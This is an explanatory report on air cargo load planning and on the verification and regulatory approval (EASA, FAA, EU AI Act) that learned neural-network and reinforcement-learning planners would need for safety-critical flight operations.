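# Verifying neural-network planners for air cargo and other safety-critical flight operations

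## How air cargo is planned and where a neural network enters

Air cargo planning means deciding which goods fly on which aircraft, how workers pack them and where each packed unit sits on board. In the mid-2010s, aircraft carried less than 1 percent of world trade by weight but about 35 percent by value, according to *The Air Cargo Load Planning Problem* (Brandt, 2017), a doctoral thesis that Lufthansa Cargo partly supported. Experienced staff have long done much of the planning by hand.

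A learned planner could make some of these decisions. It is a trained model that proposes or selects a load plan (the assignment of cargo units to positions in the aircraft), a route, a schedule or a manoeuvre. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Verification means trying to show, by proof, test or inspection, that the network meets a stated requirement. It matters because a bad load plan can leave the crew unable to control the aircraft, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of parameters what it will output for the next flight.

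### One flight from booking to take-off

Brandt describes a flight from Frankfurt to Santiago de Chile with stops at Dakar in Senegal and Viracopos in Brazil. If the aircraft is an MD-11 freighter, it has room for 26 standard pallets on the main deck and 32 half-width containers below, and can carry a payload of up to 93 tonnes.

Planning starts with booking. Most customers are freight forwarders, firms that arrange transport for many shippers. They may hold long-term contracts for space, but their shipments become known only a few days before departure. The customer states the shipment's size, weight and handling needs, and the airline accepts or refuses it. The airline loses money if it accepts too much, because staff must leave cargo behind and rebook it, or too little, because the aircraft leaves with empty space.

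In about the last 24 hours before departure, load planners settle the aircraft configuration. They choose how many unit load devices (ULDs, the standard pallets and containers of air freight) of each type to build for each destination. They work from booked weight and volume, the aircraft's specification and their own experience, and they add a few spare ULDs of low-priority cargo in case another arrives late or badly packed. A poor configuration leaves goods behind at the terminal or makes extra work at the stops.

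Workers then pack the ULDs, a step called build-up. They do most of it several hours before departure, with whatever cargo has reached their workstation, and they touch and lift the items to judge which can bear a load. They have to keep each ULD within its weight limit and permitted outline, spread heavy point loads with boards, follow the rules for dangerous goods and tie everything down. A badly packed pallet may slip or collapse when the aircraft tilts or brakes. Each finished ULD is then weighed, so the next team can use its measured weight instead of the booking figure.

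That team handles weight and balance: which ULD goes in which position. The usual method is to put heavy ULDs near the middle of the aircraft, work outwards, and then swap a few to improve the balance. The quantity that matters most is the centre of gravity, the point at which the loaded aircraft would balance. If each item has a weight W and sits at a distance r from a reference point near the nose, then

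centre of gravity = (W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …).

*Automatic air cargo selection and weight balancing* (Vancroonenburg, Verstichel and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which loads of 50, 50 and 100 at distances of 25, 45 and 75 balance at 55. In a 200-tonne aircraft, moving a five-tonne pallet ten metres aft shifts the centre of gravity by 5 × 10 / 200 metres, or 25 centimetres.

The manufacturer sets a centre-of-gravity envelope, the range of weights and balance points within which crews may fly the aircraft. If the balance point is too far forward, the nose will not lift at take-off, and if it is too far aft, the aircraft may tip onto its tail on the ground or become hard to control in the air. Fuel burn changes both the weight and the balance, so a plan has to satisfy the envelope throughout the flight. The plan also has to respect weight limits for single positions and stretches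 of floor, limits on the difference in weight between left and right, and minimum loads in some areas. It must also keep certain goods apart, such as radioactive material and food.

Inside the envelope, the aircraft's balance affects its fuel costs. Brandt cites an estimate that moving the balance point of an Airbus A340 by 75 centimetres can waste four tonnes of fuel over 10,000 kilometres. On most large modern airliners, the most economical balance point is close to the aft safety limit. Any planner that saves fuel, human or software, therefore moves the load towards that limit, where a smaller error in a pallet's weight can put the aircraft outside the envelope.

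The results go onto the load sheet, which gives the crew the aircraft's final weights and centre of gravity. Pilots use those figures to set the tailplane trim and work out take-off speeds. If the figures are wrong, the trim and speeds will not match the aircraft's actual loading.

Loading is the last step. A ramp agent, or on many freighters a loadmaster, makes sure that each ULD goes to its assigned position and that the floor latches hold it. This person can reject a badly packed unit and load a spare, but then someone must correct the load sheet. In military transport, the loadmaster also draws up the plan. For *Designing an Automatic Load Planning Tool for Military Transport Aircraft*, van Alkemade (2026) interviewed Dutch air force staff and found that they still plan loads by hand. The thesis also cites a study that put the risk of weight-and-balance accidents 8.5 times higher on cargo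 flights than on passenger flights.

Packing, position assignment, the load sheet and the physical loading all affect flight safety. Booking, the choice of ULD types and the build-up schedule mostly affect revenue and workload, as long as the later weighing and checking work properly.

### Planning by optimisation

Software can already produce load plans without any learning. The standard tool is mixed-integer programming, which describes a problem through linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Vancroonenburg and colleagues wrote such a program for the Boeing 747-400 freighter. Its central unknown is xᵢⱼ, which equals 1 if ULD i goes to position j and 0 if it does not, for 168 possible and partly overlapping positions. The envelope becomes a pair of inequalities:

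minimum balance point × total weight ≤ sum of all Wr ≤ maximum balance point × total weight.

The program checks these inequalities with the fuel tanks empty, at taxi weight, at take-off and at landing. Other inequalities cover the structural limits and the separation of dangerous goods. A solver then searches for a selection of cargo that satisfies all of them, aiming mainly for the highest value and, to a lesser extent, for a balance close to the ideal.

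The researchers compared the program with human experts on 51 real flights. The experts had left four ULDs behind in total, and the program left none. The target centre of gravity was 30 percent of the wing's mean chord (its average width from front to back). The experts' plans put it at about 25 percent, while the program came within a fraction of a point of the target. The program took about two seconds on average and never more than ten, while an expert takes ten to fifteen minutes. All its plans met every constraint in the model. That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the inputs, because the program takes the ULD weights as given, assumes that the load inside each ULD is even and relies on estimates of fuel.

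This leaves a neural network little to improve for one aircraft and at most 50 ULDs. The case for learning is stronger for larger problems. Brandt automated every step from configuration to balance and packed cargo 20 percent more densely than load plans from practice, but the computation took 13 to 38 minutes per flight. *A Combinatorial Optimization Approach for Air Cargo Palletization and Aircraft Loading* (Zhao, Dong and Zuo, 2023) solves packing and balance together for the Boeing 777 freighter. Its fastest model sometimes gave an unacceptable centre of gravity, its most thorough model took too long for practical use, and a third was a workable compromise between the two. Van Alkemade found that, for fleets of up to six military transports carrying only pallets, a mixed-integer program produced feasible plans within ten minutes in 45.5 to 100 percent of cases. Combining the program with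 tabu search, a rule-of-thumb method that explores neighbouring solutions and avoids revisiting old ones, worked better for mixed loads of troops and cargo.

Uncertainty makes planning harder still. A planner who does not yet know tomorrow's cargo has to consider many possible futures when deciding today, and their number multiplies with each further decision.

### What training does

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice for that function replaces every negative value with zero, so a small network with input x computes

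output = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The tables W and b hold the parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs score well on some measure. After training, running the network takes only the arithmetic, so it can be much faster than a solver that starts afresh for every flight.

In supervised learning, the training data include the correct answers. To forecast shipment weights, for instance, engineers collect past bookings and the weights the terminal later recorded, then train the network to reduce the difference between its forecasts and the recorded weights.

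Reinforcement learning trains a program with a score instead of correct answers. The program observes the current situation, called the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, usually in a simulator and many thousands of times. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and here it is usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some classical versions provably reach the best policy, but van Twiller, Grbic and Jensen (2025) point out in *AI2STOW* that those proofs no longer hold once a neural network represents the policy. The designer knows that the policy scored well in training but has to check separately how it behaves in other situations.

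How much harm a trained model can do depends on how its output is used. If it predicts an input, such as a shipment's weight, weighing the shipment before departure can correct an error. If it recommends a load plan, a person or a program can reject the plan, although a person with half an hour left before departure may not check it carefully. If it acts directly, as a collision-avoidance network does when it drives the flight controls, there may be no time for anyone to intervene.

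### RL-Cargo: deciding on bookings

The best-documented use of machine learning in air cargo concerns the gap between what shippers book and what they deliver. In *AI-CARGO*, Rizzo, Lucas and colleagues (2019) studied two years of booking records from a large, unnamed airline. Shippers paid no penalty for booking too much, and when they did not know a shipment's volume, they often entered an arbitrary figure. In one example, six shipments were all booked at a volume of 10.23, but the volumes received ranged from 2.8 to 26.4.

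The researchers flagged such placeholder figures, then trained a supervised model to predict the volume that would arrive. The model added up the predictions of many small decision trees and was not a neural network. Its predictions of total volume per flight leg were off by 7.8 percent on average, and by less than 10 percent on about three quarters of legs. For one rare product type, the forecast was less accurate than the booked figure.

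A second component used the forecast to accept or refuse each booking. It accepts when

R(v) + V(x + v, t − 1) > V(x, t − 1).

Here v is the predicted volume, R(v) the revenue from it, x the volume already accepted, t the number of time steps left before departure, and V the revenue still to come minus the expected cost of leaving cargo behind. In simulations of 10,000 flights at each of eleven aircraft capacities, basing decisions on predicted rather than booked volumes cut the cost of leaving cargo behind almost tenfold and raised revenue slightly.

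RL-Cargo, the successor system, makes this decision by reinforcement learning. It uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each available action, and takes the uncertainty of the volume forecast as an input. *Prescriptive learning for air-cargo revenue management* (2020) states that parts of the system ran in production at a large airline. In *Uncertainty-bounded reinforcement learning for revenue optimization in air cargo* (2022), Rizzo, Chen and colleagues compared the approach with classical dynamic programming on data from 1,000 real flights and concluded that combining prediction with decision-making is a sound basis for managing cargo revenue. However, the evidence for the acceptance policy comes from simulation, whereas the earlier system's volume forecast has been used daily.

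*Reinforcement Learning for Freight Booking Control Problems* (2021) combines supervised and reinforcement learning in another way. A supervised model predicts the cost of loading or delivering the freight after the last booking, so the reinforcement learning algorithm does not have to solve the loading or delivery problem in every simulated run.

A bad decision by any of these systems costs the airline money or delays a shipment. The terminal still weighs each ULD, and the weight-and-balance team uses those measured weights.

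### AI2STOW: loading a ship

The closest well-documented counterpart to a learned planner for placing air cargo is AI2STOW, which van Twiller and colleagues built to plan the loading of a container ship over several ports. The ship has room for 20,000 standard containers. The state consists of the cargo on board, the cargo that has arrived at the quay and the cargo that may come at later ports. An action places a quantity of one cargo class across the sections of the ship. The reward is revenue minus the cost of extra crane work. The limits on capacity and on the ship's lengthwise and vertical centre of gravity resemble those of an aircraft.

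The researchers trained the policy on simulated voyages of four ports and tested it on 30 new ones, then on longer voyages. They compared it with a mixed-integer program that lists possible future demands, and with a policy whose training only penalised broken limits. The network's raw output can break a limit, so AI2STOW corrects it with either a fast approximate step or a slower optimisation solver.

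| Method | Average profit, 4 ports | Time per voyage | Plans within limits, 4 ports | Plans within limits, 6 ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 20,647 | 1,577 s | 100% | Too large to solve |
| Learned policy, penalties only | 14,960 | 3 s | 0% | 0% |
| AI2STOW, fast correction | 25,352 | 11 s | 87% | 0% |
| AI2STOW, solver correction | 25,638 | 76 s | 100% | 100% |

The gains in profit and speed are large. But the fast version, which had produced mostly acceptable plans, produced none when the voyage grew by one port, and tuning it for four ports did not help at five. Profit also did not rise when demand exceeded the training range, although there was more cargo to carry.

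Planning cargo for a ship differs greatly from planning it for an aircraft. AI2STOW works with fractions of containers and leaves exact slots to a later stage, whereas an aircraft position holds a whole ULD or nothing. Its simulated ship is also box-shaped and carries no dangerous goods. The method still carries over to aircraft, as does the warning that a penalty during training did not keep the policy within hard limits.

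### What airlines use now

Recent industry news on AI is mostly about office work. *CargoAi highlights AI-driven time savings in air cargo operations* (STAT Times, 2026) describes tools that handle emails, shipment requests and quotations, and repeats the claim that they save thousands of working hours. *SmartKargo launches four AI apps for airline cargo operations* (STAT Times, 2026) covers applications that connect to an airline's existing cargo system and should go live within weeks. *LHR AI-powered cargo trial evaluates measurement strategies* (Henry-Fellows, 2026) reports on a trial of cargo measurement at Heathrow, where the AI would supply an input to a plan, not the plan itself.

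No airline or vendor appears to have published evidence of a learned model that assigns ULDs to positions on commercial flights. Even the military tool that van Alkemade proposed in June 2026 relies on conventional optimisation.

### How aviation grades a failure

How much evidence a learned planner needs depends on how bad its failure would be. Aviation engineers sort failure conditions by severity. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it caused by one or more failures or errors. For large aeroplanes, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives each severity class a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of a condition in that class. The industry guideline ARP4754B adds a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development work must be.

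| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ | D |
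| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from past records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates ten million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of events from one such condition over that period is 0.01.

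A DAL sets how disciplined software development and testing must be, not an acceptable failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail from random wear, but a software error is present from the start and appears whenever the right input triggers it, so the guidelines assign no failure probability to the code. A neural network fits this scheme awkwardly because much of its behaviour comes from data rather than a written design.

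These classes apply to equipment on board the aircraft, and a load-planning program usually runs in an office, but the same reasoning is still useful. The severity of a planning error depends on everything that happens between the network's output and the take-off run. A plan that puts the centre of gravity well behind the aft limit could lead to a catastrophic outcome if nobody notices, but causes a delay if a reliable check stops it at the terminal.

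The test results that researchers usually publish fall far short of such figures. AI2STOW with its solver kept all 30 four-port test plans within limits, but 30 successes in 30 trials rule out only failure rates above about one in ten, with 95 percent confidence.

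## Which approval a learned planner would need

Aviation authorities have no single licence for neural networks, so the approval a model needs depends on where it runs and who relies on it. The same trained model could need a design certificate from EASA, a change to an airline's operations manual or a declaration by a ground-handling company. A system such as RL-Cargo, which only decides which bookings are profitable, needs none of these.

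### Equipment on the aircraft

If a manufacturer builds a learned planner into an aircraft, perhaps as a computer that recommends a new route around a storm, the planner is part of the aircraft's design and has to go through type certification. In this process an authority, which in the European Union is EASA, approves the design as a whole. Under Article 14 of Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation regulation, an individual aircraft receives its certificate of airworthiness only after the applicant shows that the aircraft matches the certified design and is in a safe condition (EASA, *Section I*, 2018). A company that wants to add the planner to aircraft already in service applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers a change to an approved design.

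The applicant submits a safety assessment that grades each failure condition, with development records and test results to match the grades. After a proposal to put a deep neural network on board an aircraft, EASA wrote *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). This is a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that the existing rules did not foresee. EASA wrote it because its specifications did not adequately cover explainability, meaning how well people can understand the system's outputs, or the ethical assessment of AI. The applicant has to plan the development around EASA's guidance on machine learning and show compliance with every applicable objective in it. The condition refers to the specifications for small aeroplanes, so a large freighter would need an equivalent of its own.

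Many learned planners would not be eligible for approval at first. EASA will initially accept only learned components below DAL B that engineers trained offline by supervised learning, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. EASA would probably reject a collision-avoidance network that flew the aircraft, because its failure would be too severe. It would also reject a route planner trained by reinforcement learning, even one that only gave advice. The manufacturer cannot claim a lower DAL merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

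### A load-planning tool in the office or on a tablet

Load-planning software normally belongs to the airline, so the rules for air operations apply instead. In the EU these are in Regulation 965/2012, and the aviation authority that oversees the airline, usually a national one, enforces them. EASA's *Are there any requirements for loadmasters?* (2014) summarises the rules on loading. Qualified staff must supervise the loading, and the supervisor must sign that the load and its distribution match the documents given to the aircraft's commander. Those documents must name the person who prepared them. The airline must describe its loading methods and mass-and-balance system in its operations manual.

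Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The UK CAA's *CAT.POL.MAB.100 Mass and balance, loading* requires the aircraft's loading, mass and centre of gravity to stay within the flight manual's limits during every phase of operation. If a computer produces the mass-and-balance data, *CAT.POL.MAB.105 Mass and balance data and documentation* requires the operator to verify that the output is within those limits. The accompanying guidance, *AMC1 CAT.POL.MAB.105(b) Mass and balance data and documentation*, sets a maximum of six months between these checks. It also expects the operator to have a way to check that changes to the input data reach the system correctly and that the system keeps working properly.

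These rules apply to the loaded aircraft and its documents, whatever method chose the positions. A fairly simple way for an airline to use a learned planner is therefore to have the network propose where each ULD goes and have the existing mass-and-balance program calculate the centre of gravity from the measured weights. The airline would have to describe the new step in its manual and satisfy its authority that the procedure is safe, but it would not necessarily have to prove anything about the network's internals.

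Approval is much harder if the network itself produces the figures on the load sheet. A conventional program applies the same formula to every load, so a few test cases every six months can reveal a wrong table or a faulty update. A network can pass all those tests and still fail on a combination of cargo that nobody tested. Six months between checks is also too long if the airline retrains the network every month.

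For specialised operations, such as aerial survey or lifting work, the UK CAA's *SPO.POL.110 Mass and balance system* goes further and requires the operator to give the flight crew a way to repeat and verify any electronic mass-and-balance calculation. The requirement does not cover airline freight, but a learned load planner could meet it, because a crew can recalculate the centre of gravity from the ULDs' weights and positions without knowing why the network chose those positions.

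A cockpit tablet that replaces paper manuals and hand calculations is called an electronic flight bag. Its software is not part of the certified aircraft design, but an EU airline still needs its aviation authority's approval before its pilots use the software for mass and balance. The airline has to submit a risk assessment and an evaluation of how pilots use the display, and show that it has procedures for training pilots and keeping the software up to date.

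In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an operator's whole weight-and-balance control programme and records the approval in the operator's operations specifications, which list what that operator may do. The FAA's *Aircraft Weight and Balance Control* (2019), advisory circular AC 120-27F, describes one acceptable way to develop a programme and get it approved, and operators may propose others. Separate FAA circulars cover air cargo operations (AC 120-85) and electronic flight bags (AC 120-76). For smaller carriers that use average weights, NATA's *Act Now to Ensure Approval of Weight & Balance Program* (2021), a notice from a US trade association, lists specifications A096, A097 and A099 and advises carriers to work through changes with their FAA inspector.

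The operator's programme includes loading schedules, operational limits and "curtailments", according to *Getting to Know AC 120 27F*, a presentation from SAWE, a society of weight engineers. A curtailment narrows the manufacturer's centre-of-gravity envelope to leave room for errors. Suppose a pallet 15 metres behind the balance point of a 200-tonne aircraft weighs 5.5 tonnes instead of the recorded 5. The centre of gravity is then about 0.5 × 15 / 200 metres, or just under 4 centimetres, further aft than the load sheet shows. If the operator has moved its own aft limit forward by more than that, the aircraft stays inside the certified envelope. This margin matters more with a planner that saves fuel by loading close to the aft limit.

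### Air traffic and ground handling

A learned system that puts arriving aircraft in order or manages traffic flow belongs to an air traffic service provider. In the EU, the provider falls under Regulation 2017/373. It holds a certificate, usually from a national authority, and has to assess the safety of a change to its systems before the change goes into use. Equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart needs a certificate from EASA. An airline's own route planner does not fall under these rules merely because the airline sends its flight plan to air traffic control.

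Ground handling is closer to cargo, since the EU's definition includes load control and freight handling, and airlines often hire a handling company for both. Under EU rules that apply from March 2028, a handling company declares to its authority that it meets the requirements and submits to oversight, but does not need a certificate. If the handler uses a learned load planner, the airline is still responsible for the load and its documents under the operations rules. The two companies therefore need to agree who checks the planner's output and who tells whom when the model changes.

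### EASA's test for tools

An office load planner is a tool, whichever company uses it. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed to sort AI tools by how far people rely on them, and to use this to decide when a tool needs approval in its own right. Tool qualification means evidence that people can trust a tool whose output nobody otherwise checks. Under this proposal, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk.

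A network might assign 26 pallets to the main deck of an MD-11, with a separate plan checker, written as conventional software, testing the plan against the balance limits, the floor limits and the rules for keeping dangerous goods apart. If the checker covers every safety limit, a bad proposal from the network wastes time and fuel, and there is a good case for leaving the network unqualified. But if the checker covers only the balance limits, the output is not fully verified, and the airline is relying on the network to keep radioactive material away from food.

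Independence is harder to judge. If the network and the checker read pallet weights from the same database and a weight there is wrong, both will accept the same bad plan. A hurried load planner who approves every proposal may not be an independent check either. EASA warns in the same paper that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

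The paper is not binding. EASA offered it as a contribution to international discussion and said that each part of aviation would need its own version of the test. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025 by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows AI tools as a separate strand of work in a phase that runs until 2027. The slides also list the aviation uses of AI that EASA is considering, including traffic detection, maintenance, pilot training and air traffic flow, but cargo loading is not on the list. The first airline to propose a learned load planner may therefore have to work out with its authority what full verification means.

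EASA suggests that before authorities discuss the approval route, they should ask for the system's intended function, its operational limits, the role of people, the sources of its data, the evidence of validation and the plan for monitoring it in use. For a load planner, the operational limits would include the aircraft types and the mixes of cargo it may handle. Monitoring would include recording how often the checker or a person rejects its plans, since a rise in rejections could be the earliest sign that the cargo no longer resembles the training data.

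### EASA's AI levels

EASA also sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people. The cargo examples below are illustrations, not EASA's own.

| Level | EASA's description | Cargo use that would probably fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | A model that corrects old booking records for an archive |
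| 1: augmentation and assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A network that recommends a load plan, which a load planner accepts or changes |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that assigns each ULD a position as it leaves the scale, while a load planner watches and can override it |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A pilotless freighter that chooses its own diversion airport |

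The level depends on how the company uses a model, so one model can move between levels. Rizzo and colleagues' volume forecast would be at Level 1 if booking staff read it before deciding. If the system accepted bookings by itself under supervision, it would be at Level 2.

The level also does not measure danger, which the severity classes and DALs described earlier cover. A Level 2 booking system can lose money but is unlikely to harm anyone, whereas a Level 1 load planner can contribute to an accident if the person who approves its plans misses a serious error. An applicant needs both the level and the severity, because fewer people can catch an error at higher levels, and the damage from a missed error increases with severity.

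### EU law at the end of 2026

The EU has no finished rules for learned systems in aviation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first draft, a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07) on which anyone may comment. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should keep aviation at its present level of safety. The draft covers AI at Levels 1 and 2. It includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning (training on data without correct answers) but leaves reinforcement learning for later. RL-Cargo and AI2STOW both use policies trained by reinforcement learning, so a planner built the same way would fall outside the draft.

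Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The general specifications will not by themselves change the rules for airlines or air traffic providers. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is meant to do that, according to the announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA's plan for the whole project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations or sets of rules to amend, including those for air operations, air traffic management, ground handling and drones.

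In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August. The concept paper is guidance, and an applicant cannot treat a draft of it as settled policy.

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, underlies EASA's work and sets rules for AI across the economy. In many industries, suppliers of high-risk AI will have to comply directly with the Act's detailed requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For aviation, Article 108 instead amends the EU's aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI systems that are "safety components". An airline or manufacturer would therefore meet the requirements as set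 out in the aviation rules, and deal with its usual aviation authority.

The original Article 108, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, required future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones to take the AI Act's requirements into account. It left out air operations and ground handling, where a load-planning tool would normally fall. The EU closed this gap in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which extends the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on air operations, aerodromes and ground handling. Any new EU rule on learned load planners that count as safety components must now take the AI Act's requirements into account. For cargo planning, this is a larger change than the technical correction described in the regulation's preamble.

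Whether a load planner counts as a safety component is open to argument. The amended definition covers any part of a product or AI system that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The Omnibus excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that moves pallets to save fuel is meant to optimise performance, but a bad plan can put the aircraft outside its envelope.

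An airline could reply that an independent check stops bad plans, so a failure of the network alone endangers nobody. It could also argue that a program in an office is not a component of the aircraft. The European Union does not settle either point in the new definition. The second EASA proposal would be the natural place to settle them, since it will cover each area of aviation separately.

The Omnibus also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. But airlines must already follow the existing mass-and-balance rules for any load plan, and EASA can already impose special conditions on equipment in an aircraft.

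### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to approve individual applications first and write general standards later. Its main policy document is the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of 2024, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The FAA wants applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to start with uses where a failure would do little harm. It will begin with "learned" AI, which no longer changes after training, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. It holds designers and developers responsible for what a system does. The roadmap suggests gaining early experience in cargo operations and with experimental and uncrewed aircraft.

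When the rules do not cover part of an aircraft or equipment design, the FAA and the applicant settle the question in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed way to show compliance. The best-documented example for a learned planner is a function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function for the trial because the pilot makes the decision, which put it at DAL D.

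Collins first gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design and its operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions under which it is meant to work. The paper also described the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, the training process and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Although the network was only one part of the software, the FAA did not treat it more leniently.

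This is the closest precedent for a learned planner on board an aircraft, but it is a favourable case because engineers can compare the network with a conventional algorithm that produces the same kind of recommendation. Engineers could check a load planner the same way on problems small enough for a mixed-integer program to solve, but this is much harder on the large problems for which an airline would most want a network. The agreement also covers only one low-risk function, and an issue paper does not set a general rule for other applicants.

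The issue paper process covers aircraft and equipment designs. An American cargo airline that wanted to use a learned load planner in its office would instead ask the FAA inspectors who oversee its operations to approve a change to its weight-and-balance programme. The airline could use the Collins precedent to help explain what evidence a neural network needs, but the precedent would not determine the inspectors' decision.

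European and American practice may move closer. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to align how they approve advanced aviation technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems. The agencies did not announce common requirements for neural networks, so a manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets still has to plan for separate discussions with each agency.

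### Autonomous freighters and delivery drones

Companies that carry cargo without a pilot on board have won several kinds of approval. In 2019 the FAA gave Wing, a drone company owned by Alphabet, an air carrier certificate, which allows it to deliver goods for payment. In 2022 it gave Matternet's M2 delivery drone a type certificate, which approves the design. Reliable Robotics, which is automating the Cessna Caravan, a small aircraft widely used by cargo airlines, announced in 2023 that the FAA had accepted its certification plan. This means the FAA agreed on how the company would show compliance, but had not approved the finished system. The company intended to meet existing rules without special conditions or exemptions, which would be difficult if a neural network controlled the aircraft.

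Amazon's delivery drones come closer to an approved use of machine learning. The company said in 2019 that they used it to detect obstacles. In May 2024 it announced that the FAA would let the drones fly beyond the operator's sight, after inspectors had watched their detect-and-avoid system respond to real aircraft. That permission covers a particular operation with small drones, and the FAA did not accept a general method for certifying neural networks by granting it. A delivery drone can also do far less damage than a loaded freighter.

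For learned equipment on aircraft with pilots, the public record contains agreements and expectations but no approvals. Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for pilots, says an FAA issue paper and a similar EASA document on its neural networks date from April 2022, and lists certifying a specific product as the next step. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve AI systems that warn of runway overruns first, followed by systems that detect traffic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have published an approval for a system that plans how to load or route cargo.

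## What evidence the authorities and industry ask for

Every route to approval requires evidence that the software does its job and does nothing dangerous. Aviation's long-standing methods for producing this evidence rely on people having written down how the software should behave. EASA and the standards bodies are therefore developing a new kind of evidence for trained models, which EASA calls learning assurance.

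### Why conventional software assurance does not fit

Developers of aircraft software rely mainly on two guidelines, ARP4754B and DO-178C. They use ARP4754B to break down what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software. They then follow DO-178C to refine the software requirements, write code to meet them, and record which code serves which requirement, so that a reviewer can find out why any line is there.

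People cannot directly understand the design of a trained model or trace its details to the function it should perform. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the committee that is writing a standard for machine learning, describes this as the gap in current practice. For example, no load plan may put the centre of gravity behind the aft limit. A conventional plan checker enforces this requirement with a few lines of code that compare two numbers. A network that has learned to avoid such plans has no such lines, because thousands of parameters produce the behaviour together, and no engineer chose any of them for that purpose.

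DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests run. At DAL C the tests must execute every statement, and at DALs B and A they must also exercise the decisions in the code, more thoroughly at A than at B. This finds forgotten or untested code in ordinary software but almost nothing in a network. The small network shown earlier, W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, takes a few lines of code, and a single input can run all of them. That test shows that the arithmetic works, but any dangerous behaviour comes from the numbers in W and b.

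A finer coverage measure helps little, because each unit in the middle layer either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to test. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that attention has shifted from covering the code to covering the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions of use.

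### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of ever larger parts. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W in a joint project that ended in 2020. The W runs down through data to training, up to a check of the trained model, down to its implementation as working software, and up to a check of the deployed model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the follow-up project, which worked out the implementation steps.

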